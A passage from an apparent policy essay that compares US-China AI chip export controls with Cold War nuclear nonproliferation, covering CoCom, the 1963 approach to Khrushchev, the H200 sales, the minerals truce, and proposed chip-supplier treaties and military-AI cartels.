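The United States began requiring licenses for exports to the Soviet bloc in the late 1940s, and according to the US National Academies, Congress gave these peacetime controls a legal basis in 1949. An American embargo achieved little if a Soviet buyer could get the same machine in Britain or West Germany, so from 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted their exports together through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom).

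CoCom met in Paris and had no founding treaty. Its members were eventually all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They made decisions unanimously and carried them out through their own export laws. A declassified CIA paper describes its three embargo lists, which covered munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools, and seldom about weapons or reactors.

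In June 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell one of the most powerful computers of the day to a Soviet weather center. Less than two months later, Leonid Brezhnev warned President Carter about the South African test site. The United States tightened its technology controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and again under President Reagan, yet the two governments kept working together against proliferation through the 1980s.

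CoCom embargoed nuclear goods, including reactors, their components and sources of fissile material. But the Soviet Union had tested a bomb before CoCom first met and could make all of these things itself, so the embargo didn't deprive it of anything it needed for its arsenal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state.

Soviet help against proliferation also did nothing to make CoCom stricter. The invented example of joint enforcement shows why that matters. With five hold-outs, each partner gained 20 from acting together, and controls that cost one partner 25 drove it away. That assumed the whole loss came from the joint arrangement. Suppose instead that a partner loses $d_0$ to the controls if it stays out and $d_1$ if it joins, and that joint enforcement collapses without it. With $h$ hold-outs, joining pays as long as

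$$30 - 2h > d_1 - d_0.$$

The Soviet Union lost about as much from CoCom whether it joined or stayed out, so CoCom did not affect whether joining was worthwhile, however large the loss. If China's loss from American controls was already 15 and joining raised it to 25, the added loss would be 10, and China would still gain by joining. If joining raised the loss from 5 to 30, China would stay out.

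A country targeted by export controls may therefore help its opponent with many things, but it has little reason to stop its own evasion of those controls. China could, for example, help keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon without giving up any chips. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, days after new American chip restrictions, that they shared an interest in doing so, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

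Limits on AI in third states are different, because Chinese companies get computing power by buying chips smuggled through those states and renting chips in data centers there. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on November 16 the Trump administration moved to limit sales to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. If Beijing helped locate every advanced chip in Malaysia or the Gulf, it would be helping Washington enforce that rule against Chinese companies.

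### The approach to Moscow in 1963

China's own nuclear history is a closer parallel to its position in AI than the Soviet Union's is. The Soviet Union already had the bomb when it agreed to keep it from others, whereas China had not yet built one when Washington first tried to organize joint action against it.

President Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that a nuclear test ban was mainly meant to stop or delay the Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to reconstruct his administration's search for Soviet help. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the open use of force against China unrealistic, but added that Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then drafted a plan that began with Soviet persuasion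 and ended with joint air strikes on Chinese nuclear plants. To get Soviet help, Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the Multilateral Force, the planned NATO nuclear fleet. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

In May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private exchange about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, but Dobrynin complained about the NATO fleet instead. In July the diplomat Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. The British were also taking part, but agreed that Harriman should raise China with Khrushchev alone because the subject was so sensitive, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Historians disagree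 about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

Three days after receiving that instruction, Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had pressed the subject with Khrushchev and his foreign minister "without anything to show for it". Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained. He also had political reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and he could hardly have defended an attack on another communist country to his colleagues. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev preferred to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to sign the test ban.

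Bundy tried again in September 1964. Dobrynin replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower, and China tested its first bomb three weeks later.

The superpowers' roles reversed in 1969. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. The Nixon administration made clear it would not welcome one, partly because it had begun to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The superpowers cooperated against nuclear programs in much weaker countries, but each declined when the other proposed acting against China.

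In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, estimated that destroying China's nuclear plants would delay its program by four or five years at most. He thought other governments would accept an attack more readily if China had violated a general arms control treaty, but that China would probably have the bomb before anyone finished negotiating one. China did get the bomb first, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to treat it as an existing nuclear power.

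Beijing had protested since 1962 against Soviet participation in nonproliferation talks. On the day of its first nuclear test, in 1964, it announced that it wanted "to break the superpower monopoly", as Burr and Richelson recount. It later condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, even though the treaty favored the five nuclear-weapon states and the 1964 test qualified China as one of them. While China was still outside the treaty, it also helped Pakistan, which had not joined either. A. Q. Khan later wrote that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons.

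China joined the treaty only in 1992, after the Soviet collapse and almost three decades after its first nuclear test. It entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Efforts to stop China from getting nuclear weapons did not permanently keep it out of the nonproliferation system, but it joined only after those efforts had failed and its arsenal was secure.

### The H200 offer

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, the A100 and H100. A year later it blocked a slower substitute, the H800. In April 2025 it blocked the even slower H20, then allowed it again that summer. Each chip had met the previous rules when Nvidia designed it, so Chinese customers learned that a legal supply could end at short notice.

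President Trump loosened the rules in December 2025, when he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip with more than six times the computing speed of the H20. The formal rule followed in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists its conditions:

- Total shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
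- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Buyers had to follow screening procedures.
- Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China incurred a 25 percent tariff.

Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips but required most of the chips to stay outside mainland China. Together, the ten companies could have bought up to a million.

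In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. By then the obstacle was Beijing, which had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes this to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology.

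A company with 10,000 H200s would need about 260 days to train the hypothetical frontier model that took 26,000 chips 100 days. The chips in Hong Kong could have trained 23 such models at once. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, and each is somewhat slower than an H200. Beijing was therefore leaving more computing power idle than Huawei planned to produce that year, even though Chinese companies were short of it.

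On November 17 Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments and did not include them in its sales forecast. It gave no reason. In the quarter ending October 25 it had sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers, so deliveries may have grown since Kessler's testimony, though some of those chips could be outside the mainland.

Beijing may have been holding out for better chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Washington never approved sales to China of Blackwell, the generation in between. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump has talked of selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they too will be old. But better chips might not have changed Beijing's decision, since Xi told senior officials in April 2025 that China needed "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software.

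### Minerals and the trade truce

China has also learned to use its own chokepoints. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Chipmakers need gallium, and arms manufacturers need all three. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts.

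| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Blocked the H800 and similar chips | Announced license requirements for graphite days later |
| December 2024 | Restricted more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announced tariffs on most countries, then blocked the H20 | Put export controls on seven rare earths |
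| September and October 2025 | Extended its trade blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Extended rare-earth controls to some goods made abroad |
| November 2025 | Cut some tariffs and suspended the blacklist extension | Suspended the minerals ban and the newest rare-earth controls |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips abroad | Threatened countermeasures, but extended its suspensions |

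China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 copied the American foreign direct product rule. They would have required a Chinese license even for a product made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of its value. A Korean or Dutch company could have needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to sell the same machine.

These countermeasures helped force Washington into the truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in late October 2025. The truce now runs until January 10, 2027, and China's suspension of the minerals ban until January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that Beijing has only paused the restrictions aimed at the United States. China's general licensing rules remain, as does its ban on mineral exports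 to the American military. On November 25 Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The truce has not protected China from new chip rules. Its commerce ministry said the November restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings, yet a week later it extended the pause on mineral export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is its best hope. She warns that renewed rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

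Each government can now seriously hurt the other's industry, which gives both a reason for restraint. This restraint is more like nuclear deterrence than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since the two countries have agreed to stop withholding some goods from each other for short periods but have not agreed to withhold anything from anyone else.

### A lead to bargain with, or a market for Huawei

Defenders of the chip controls can argue that the controls bring an agreement closer, because China has more to gain from a deal when it is behind and short of chips than when it is level with the United States. The Cairo Review quotes a strategy of this kind from a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which democracies would isolate their adversaries until those countries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Beijing's efforts to stop further controls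 suggest that the existing ones hurt China, and Chinese AI founders blame a shortage of computing power for their country's lag.

The bargain for the rest of the world is the one the nuclear treaty offered states without the bomb. The Soviet Union never accepted those terms, and nobody expected it to. If China accepted them for AI, it would become another state subject to the limits, and Washington would enforce them alone.

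A lead is also useful in a negotiation only if the country that holds it will trade some of it away. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) shows how reluctant Americans may be. RAND notes that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Those locks made warheads safer without making them more powerful, whereas some methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. Sharing such methods could shrink the American lead, and even a few months' lead could be important, so RAND prefers to discuss matters such as incident reporting. If a few months are too valuable to risk on safety research, Washington is unlikely to give up years of advantage in chips in return for China's help with third states.

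Critics think the controls are destroying the advantage they are supposed to protect. Every sale Nvidia can't make is a possible sale for Huawei, which spends the income on better chips and factories. The Cairo Review points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China. Once that supply chain can also serve foreign customers, the United States will no longer control a chokepoint.

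But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It created a state investment fund for chips in 2014, and a 2015 plan aimed to make 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Export controls on finished chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but controls on lithography machines limit how many chips they can make. In principle, Washington could allow chip sales to China while still blocking the machines, which would take customers from Huawei without adding to its capacity.

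The H200 offer came close to testing that idea. American permission should have drawn Chinese companies back to Nvidia, but Beijing kept most of the chips out and left the market to domestic suppliers. By then, Beijing had watched Washington allow and forbid one Nvidia chip after another. China probably wanted independence before the controls, but they gave it good reason to distrust any foreign supply, and lifting them for a year did not restore that trust.

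Both sides of this argument could be right at different times. The controls give the United States a real lead for now, but they also motivate China to close it. If the United States can use that lead in bargaining, it will be most useful before Chinese factories catch up.

### What China would need

In 1968 the Soviet Union had only about a third as many warheads as the United States, but it could already retaliate with devastating force. This ability to retaliate is the parity Nuti emphasizes. Once the Soviet Union had it, extra warheads added little to its security, so it could accept having fewer than the United States.

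It is much harder to say how much AI is enough. If leading models continue to spread within months, as they have recently, China can accept being slightly behind. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a small lead could grow, and the country behind would have reason to reject any agreement that preserved the gap. China might not need equality with the United States to accept an agreement, but it would need to believe that the agreement would not keep it permanently behind.

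Recognition would be the easiest thing to grant China. A joint agreement could name the United States and China as the two states entitled to train the most powerful models, much as the nuclear treaty recognized five nuclear-weapon states. But China turned down that recognition for 24 years, while it saw the treaty as a tool of its rivals, so recognition alone would probably not be enough.

A promise not to turn joint controls against China would be worth more. In the example, Washington could keep some restrictions as long as the extra harm to China from joining stayed below 20. It might exempt Chinese customers of approved foreign data centers, or agree that a chip registry would report only a third state's own large training runs and not who rents its computers. But the same records would show American officials where Chinese companies get their chips. Beijing would have to either trust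 those officials not to look, or demand that somebody else keep the records.

Washington's largest concession would be a dependable supply of advanced chips or of the machines to make them. Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it would give little in return for older chips, which Washington can cut off at any time. Newer chips or lithography machines would be more attractive, but supplying them would shrink the American lead, and supporters of the MATCH Act in Congress would strongly oppose it. CNA quotes Beijing's call for "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which is too general to show how much Beijing would ask for.

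China may eventually get what it needs without any concession, by making enough advanced chips at home. American controls would then do it little harm, and it would have its own supply to withhold from third states. The chip market would look more like the nuclear market of 1975, with a major supplier on each side and a reason for both to stop undercutting each other. Washington could no longer deny a country chips by acting alone, but it would gain a partner with less to fear from joint controls.

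Nobody knows how long that would take. In the meantime, AI would keep spreading, and third states would need fewer and fewer chips to train a model like today's best.

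## Forms of joint enforcement that remain possible

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to copy the whole nuclear arrangement while American chip controls hold China back. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three narrower designs could work without some of the six conditions. The two governments could limit joint action to criminals and terrorists. The countries that supply AI chips could sell them only to governments that regulate AI. Leading states and companies could form a cartel to keep military AI recognizable.

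### Joint action against criminals and terrorists

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that export controls have slowed China but can't stop it from eventually having very powerful AI. As the two countries advance the frontier, others can copy their systems more easily, and someone might adapt a model to design a pathogen. The paper proposes that the United States limit cooperation with China to dangers of this kind and otherwise keep competing. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise signed arms control agreements while competing to sell reactors.

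The two countries could start by warning each other about dangerous users. If an American company blocks a group that asks for help with a pathogen, the group can take its questions to a Chinese company. A warning through the new incident channel would help the Chinese company recognize the group. The governments would first have to decide what the channel is for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

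Warnings do little good once anyone can download a dangerous model, so the governments would also need matching limits on release. They could agree on a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and each would forbid its own companies to publish any model that the test shows can do this.

One country gains little by restraining its companies alone. Suppose that American developers reach the dangerous level first, Chinese developers follow after 6 months, French ones after 12 and South Korean ones after 18. These numbers are invented. The time gained is the shortest lag among developers who have not accepted the limit:

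$$T = \min(L_{\text{unrestrained}}).$$

American restraint alone gains 6 months. The gain rises to 12 months if China joins, and to 18 if France joins too. If France joined without China, the gain would stay at 6 months.

The two powers would therefore need only a few other countries at first, starting with those closest to the frontier and adding others roughly in order of their distance from it. They would ask each country to apply the same release rule and to stop its cloud companies from hosting forbidden models. Brundage and Werner do not discuss other countries, but few governments would want to defend publishing instructions for a pathogen. The rule would also bind American and Chinese companies, so it would resemble Resolution 1540 more than collusion between the two powers.

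Violations of a limit on publishing models would be easy to detect, because either government could download a published model and test it. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to verify their commitments by tracking computing power. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A limit on publication would need much less verification than that. But neither government would necessarily notice if a model were stolen or sold privately, and nobody can recall a model after its release.

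Biology is a better place to start than hacking, where limits would be harder to agree on. Open-weight models that can write working attacks are already available, and attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. The United States and China would probably keep unrestricted models for their own intelligence agencies, while countries without their own developers would lose a tool for protecting their networks. Those countries would have good reason to resent this collusion.

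Some signs suggest that the two leaders would accept a narrow arrangement. The Chinese account of their November meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If so, Trump may become less willing to cooperate as China catches up.

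### A treaty among the chip suppliers

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules. An international AI agency would set standards for regulating frontier training and check whether governments met them. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not certified. A country that later met the standards could then buy them.

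To qualify, a government would have to require developers to assess risks before a frontier training run, protect model weights, report how they use large data centers, and submit models for independent testing. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that use weak regulation to attract AI developers, as tax havens use low taxes to attract companies.

He would build the system in four phases:

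1. The suppliers set up a chip registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Every sale adds to a chain of custody, and the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check chips at random.
3. Chipmakers add hardware controls. These could verify a chip's location, limit how many chips a user can connect, or stop an unlicensed chip.
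4. The suppliers make access to chips depend on the agency's certificate.

Random audits work well against large diversions. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips is missing and auditors check $k$ chips, they find at least one missing chip with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Suppose the registry lists a million chips and a smuggler has diverted 26,000, enough for the hypothetical frontier model described earlier. Auditors who check 100 chips have a 93 percent chance of discovering the diversion. If the smuggler has diverted 3,600, the chance falls to 30 percent, and the auditors would have to check about 730 chips for a 93 percent chance. These figures assume that owners can't predict which chips the auditors will choose and can't show them fakes.

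Hardware can make the location checks cheaper. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. On-chip controls may take most of a decade to develop and deploy, but the suppliers could start refusing exports sooner through ordinary licensing. The security and reporting terms that Washington set for G42 and Humain in 2025 are a small example of conditional sales.

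Belfield expects the supplier countries to take part because they would not want unregulated foreign developers to endanger them or undercut their own companies.

But the United States might not meet the agreement's standards. President Trump has revoked the reporting rules that were in force when Belfield wrote in 2024, and his framework is voluntary. The suppliers could exempt the United States, but they would then be asking the United Arab Emirates to accept rules that the US government rejects for itself.

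Belfield argues that the agreement would treat China better than the controls in force when he wrote, which denied it the best chips whatever it did. Under the agreement, China could regain access by showing that it met the standards. He still expects China to stay out of the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the controls and Western fears of espionage. He proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together without China and reassure it by sharing edited risk assessments.

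This offer is weak because China would have to open its AI industry to an agency designed by its rivals, in return for chips that those rivals could cut off again. Beijing has already turned away most of the H200s that Washington approved on much easier terms. If China refused to join, the agreement could still work until Huawei had many chips to export, but would then need Beijing's help.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a more radical answer to China's grievance, which is to merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory with more computing power than any other. Each country would get its own version of every model and about half the chips for running them, so neither would have to fear falling behind. Belfield calls a joint project "neither feasible nor desirable", partly because of espionage. Even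 a successful laboratory would only give third states a stronger competitor, not limit their AI development.

### A cartel of states and companies

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel in which the United States, China, other leading states and major companies would agree on ways to keep military AI recognizable and would set stricter rules for outsiders. The cartel would not limit who has powerful AI.

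Vaynman and Volpe leave the exact rules to later research but give examples:

- Developers would embed a cryptographic watermark in every military system, to identify it during an inspection.
- Armed forces would run AI on special chips or develop it on networks with no connection to civilian ones.
- Military systems would record their reasoning in a form that people can follow, which civilian systems would not have to do.
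- Auditors would regularly check that these features were present and working.

Members would spread the rules by refusing military AI or security guarantees to countries that did not comply. The record of reasoning could also make it possible to partly check compliance with the presidents' understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions, since auditors could see afterwards whether a person had approved an attack. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect that understanding, according to The Straits Times. The cartel also depends on keeping competition in AI separate from agreements on how armies use it.

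Companies would have commercial reasons to take part. Vaynman and Volpe identify three such reasons in older industries. Wood with a Forest Stewardship Council certificate sells for more, and some large retailers buy only certified wood. American chemical companies stood to lose $600 million a year if members of the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of regulated markets. In the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, 86 countries provide customs checks that diamond companies could not run themselves. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could offer similar rewards.

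The comparison with certified wood has a flaw, though. Retailers want customers to see the certificate, but an army may prefer a weapon its enemy can't recognize, so it might pay more for AI without a watermark.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that Washington and Beijing would need other countries to take part, and for weapons this is convincing. If the United States and China marked their military drones but Turkey, a large exporter, did not, an unmarked drone could still belong to an army.

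Even a large cartel would have trouble catching cheats. A watermark can identify a system as military, but a system without one may still be military, because a government that wants to hide it can leave the watermark out. To find hidden military systems, inspectors would have to examine civilian ones, which brings back the arms control "dead zone". Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later deception harder, and they give the example of Iran, which had accepted nuclear inspections. Yet Iran hid the Natanz plant until 2002. Its commitments did not reveal the plant, though they helped other governments put pressure on Iran after the discovery.

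### The cartel's assumptions in 2026

Vaynman and Volpe say their cartel is possible only if the first country to reach a breakthrough cannot use it to eliminate its rivals, if a hidden military system brings only a small and short-lived advantage, and if the rules do not expose company secrets that matter to national security. They expect the leading countries to reach each milestone at about the same time, and companies to announce their breakthroughs to attract customers.

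Progress in 2026 partly supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The best open-weight models seem to be only months behind the frontier, though the real lag may be longer than public tests suggest. But governments have begun to restrict models that are good at hacking, so the argument can rely less on commercial publicity than it could in 2025.

A constant lag in months can also conceal a growing gap in ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of $g$ each year, and AI makes that progress $k$ times as fast, a lead of $L$ years is worth as much as multiplying one's computing power by

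$$g^{kL}.$$

With $g = 2.8$ and no acceleration, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.7. If AI sped up progress fivefold, the same lead would amount to a factor of 13. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a short lag is not enough to make the cartel safe.

The available time is uncertain too. Vaynman and Volpe expect that AI will match people at most economically valuable work in the early to mid-2030s. In the same volume, Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do on a computer. The nuclear suppliers began meeting seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. On Brundage's forecast, the cartel would have about one year.

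The first assumption is that even a large lead need not be decisive. This is fairly safe for the United States and China if Fearon is right that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, but less safe for Germany or Japan, which have no nuclear weapons of their own. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government convinced that its rival is about to win might attack or cheat even if Fearon is right.

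The advantage a country gains by cheating depends on the weapon. A hidden hacking system could attack thousands of networks at once before anyone knew it existed. A disguised warship would still take years to build, and the country would need many of them. The cartel is therefore more plausible for ships, aircraft and drones than for cyber weapons.

### Whether nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong model

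In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether for three reasons. Nuclear technology has few important uses besides weapons (it supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy), while AI is useful in almost every industry. Governments can control access to enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent input. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's value grows gradually as it improves.

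They conclude that an export cartel can't work, because it must control something buyers can't get elsewhere, and they expect the few companies that dominate the chip supply to lose that position. Restrictions also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. If open-weight models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, crime and military work, controlling the best chips will achieve even less.

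Hatz's reply that even a failed comparison can teach something supports studying the nuclear record, but it does not show that an AI cartel would work. A better answer to Horowitz and Kahn is that the superpowers never fully controlled nuclear supply either, yet the Nuclear Suppliers Group still made a bomb harder to build. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls provide time and ask how governments should use it. Belfield would use it to set up regulation before the suppliers lose their advantage.

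Their point about gradual value is harder to answer, because a country with half the chips it wants still has substantial AI capability. This is a serious problem for any attempt to keep third states permanently behind. It matters less for limits on misuse, because a particular danger can emerge at something closer to a threshold, such as when a model becomes able to help a novice make a pathogen. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn were unsure whether that danger was real.

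They would rather rely on organizations that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The United States does not let foreign airlines add flights to its airports if their home country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Belfield's plan is similar in that it would make access to chips depend on regulation. The main difference is that an airline can't easily do without American airports, whereas an AI developer may find other chips or use a published model.

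### The objection of excluded states

Italy complained of "second-class" status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and limits on AI would invite the same complaint. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair and arrogant, and thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. Hatz describes a broader worry that any club of technologically advanced states would widen the divide between its members and everyone else. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the American plan of 1946 because it would have preserved US nuclear dominance, and who expect rivals to raise the same objection to an AI plan that locks in one country's lead.

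The complaint is stronger for AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that a government that buys fewer weapons can spend the savings on housing or hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up medical and scientific progress. Their argument is about the United States and China, but it applies at least as well to India or Brazil. A limit on frontier AI would require most countries to give up a technology they want, whereas most had no desire for the nuclear weapons they renounced under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

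Defenders can reply that an excluded country could end its exclusion. Any country could earn Belfield's certificate by regulating its developers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. The agency he proposes would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy. Many governments have no prospect of training a frontier model, so they would lose little by accepting limits and would gain if their neighbors accepted them too.

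These replies work only if the rules are the same for everyone. A country could reasonably accept Belfield's standards only if American developers had to meet them too. Using a model on another country's servers is also a poor substitute for having it, since the supplier can cut off access. The objection is weakest against limits on pathogen-making models, which would bind every developer, and strongest against the cartel, which would openly set stricter rules for outsiders.

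### The designs against the six conditions

The designs differ most in how much they need China and in what they would have to detect:

| Condition | Limits on misuse | Secure Chips Agreement | Cartel for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dominant powers with a common fear | Largely met, since both fear criminals and accidents | Not needed while the suppliers control the best chips | Needs more than two powers, all of which prefer recognizable weapons |
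| Control over allies | Needed for the few allies with strong developers | Needed for Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Needed to spread the rules; China has few allies to persuade |
| Control of a scarce input | Of little use, because published models need few chips | Met for now, but not once China exports many chips | Replaced by access to government customers and military technology |
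| Slow diffusion | Not met; each new participant gains months | Partly met, because chips spread slowly but developers need fewer of them | Doubtful; members must agree before armies adopt AI widely |
| Detectable programs | Met for published models, not for theft or private sales | Met for large clusters, not for small ones | Poorly met, because a cheat can leave out the watermark |
| A partner that is not itself the target | Mostly met, because the same limits bind both | Not met; China would probably stay outside | Partly met; China would be a member but still face chip controls |
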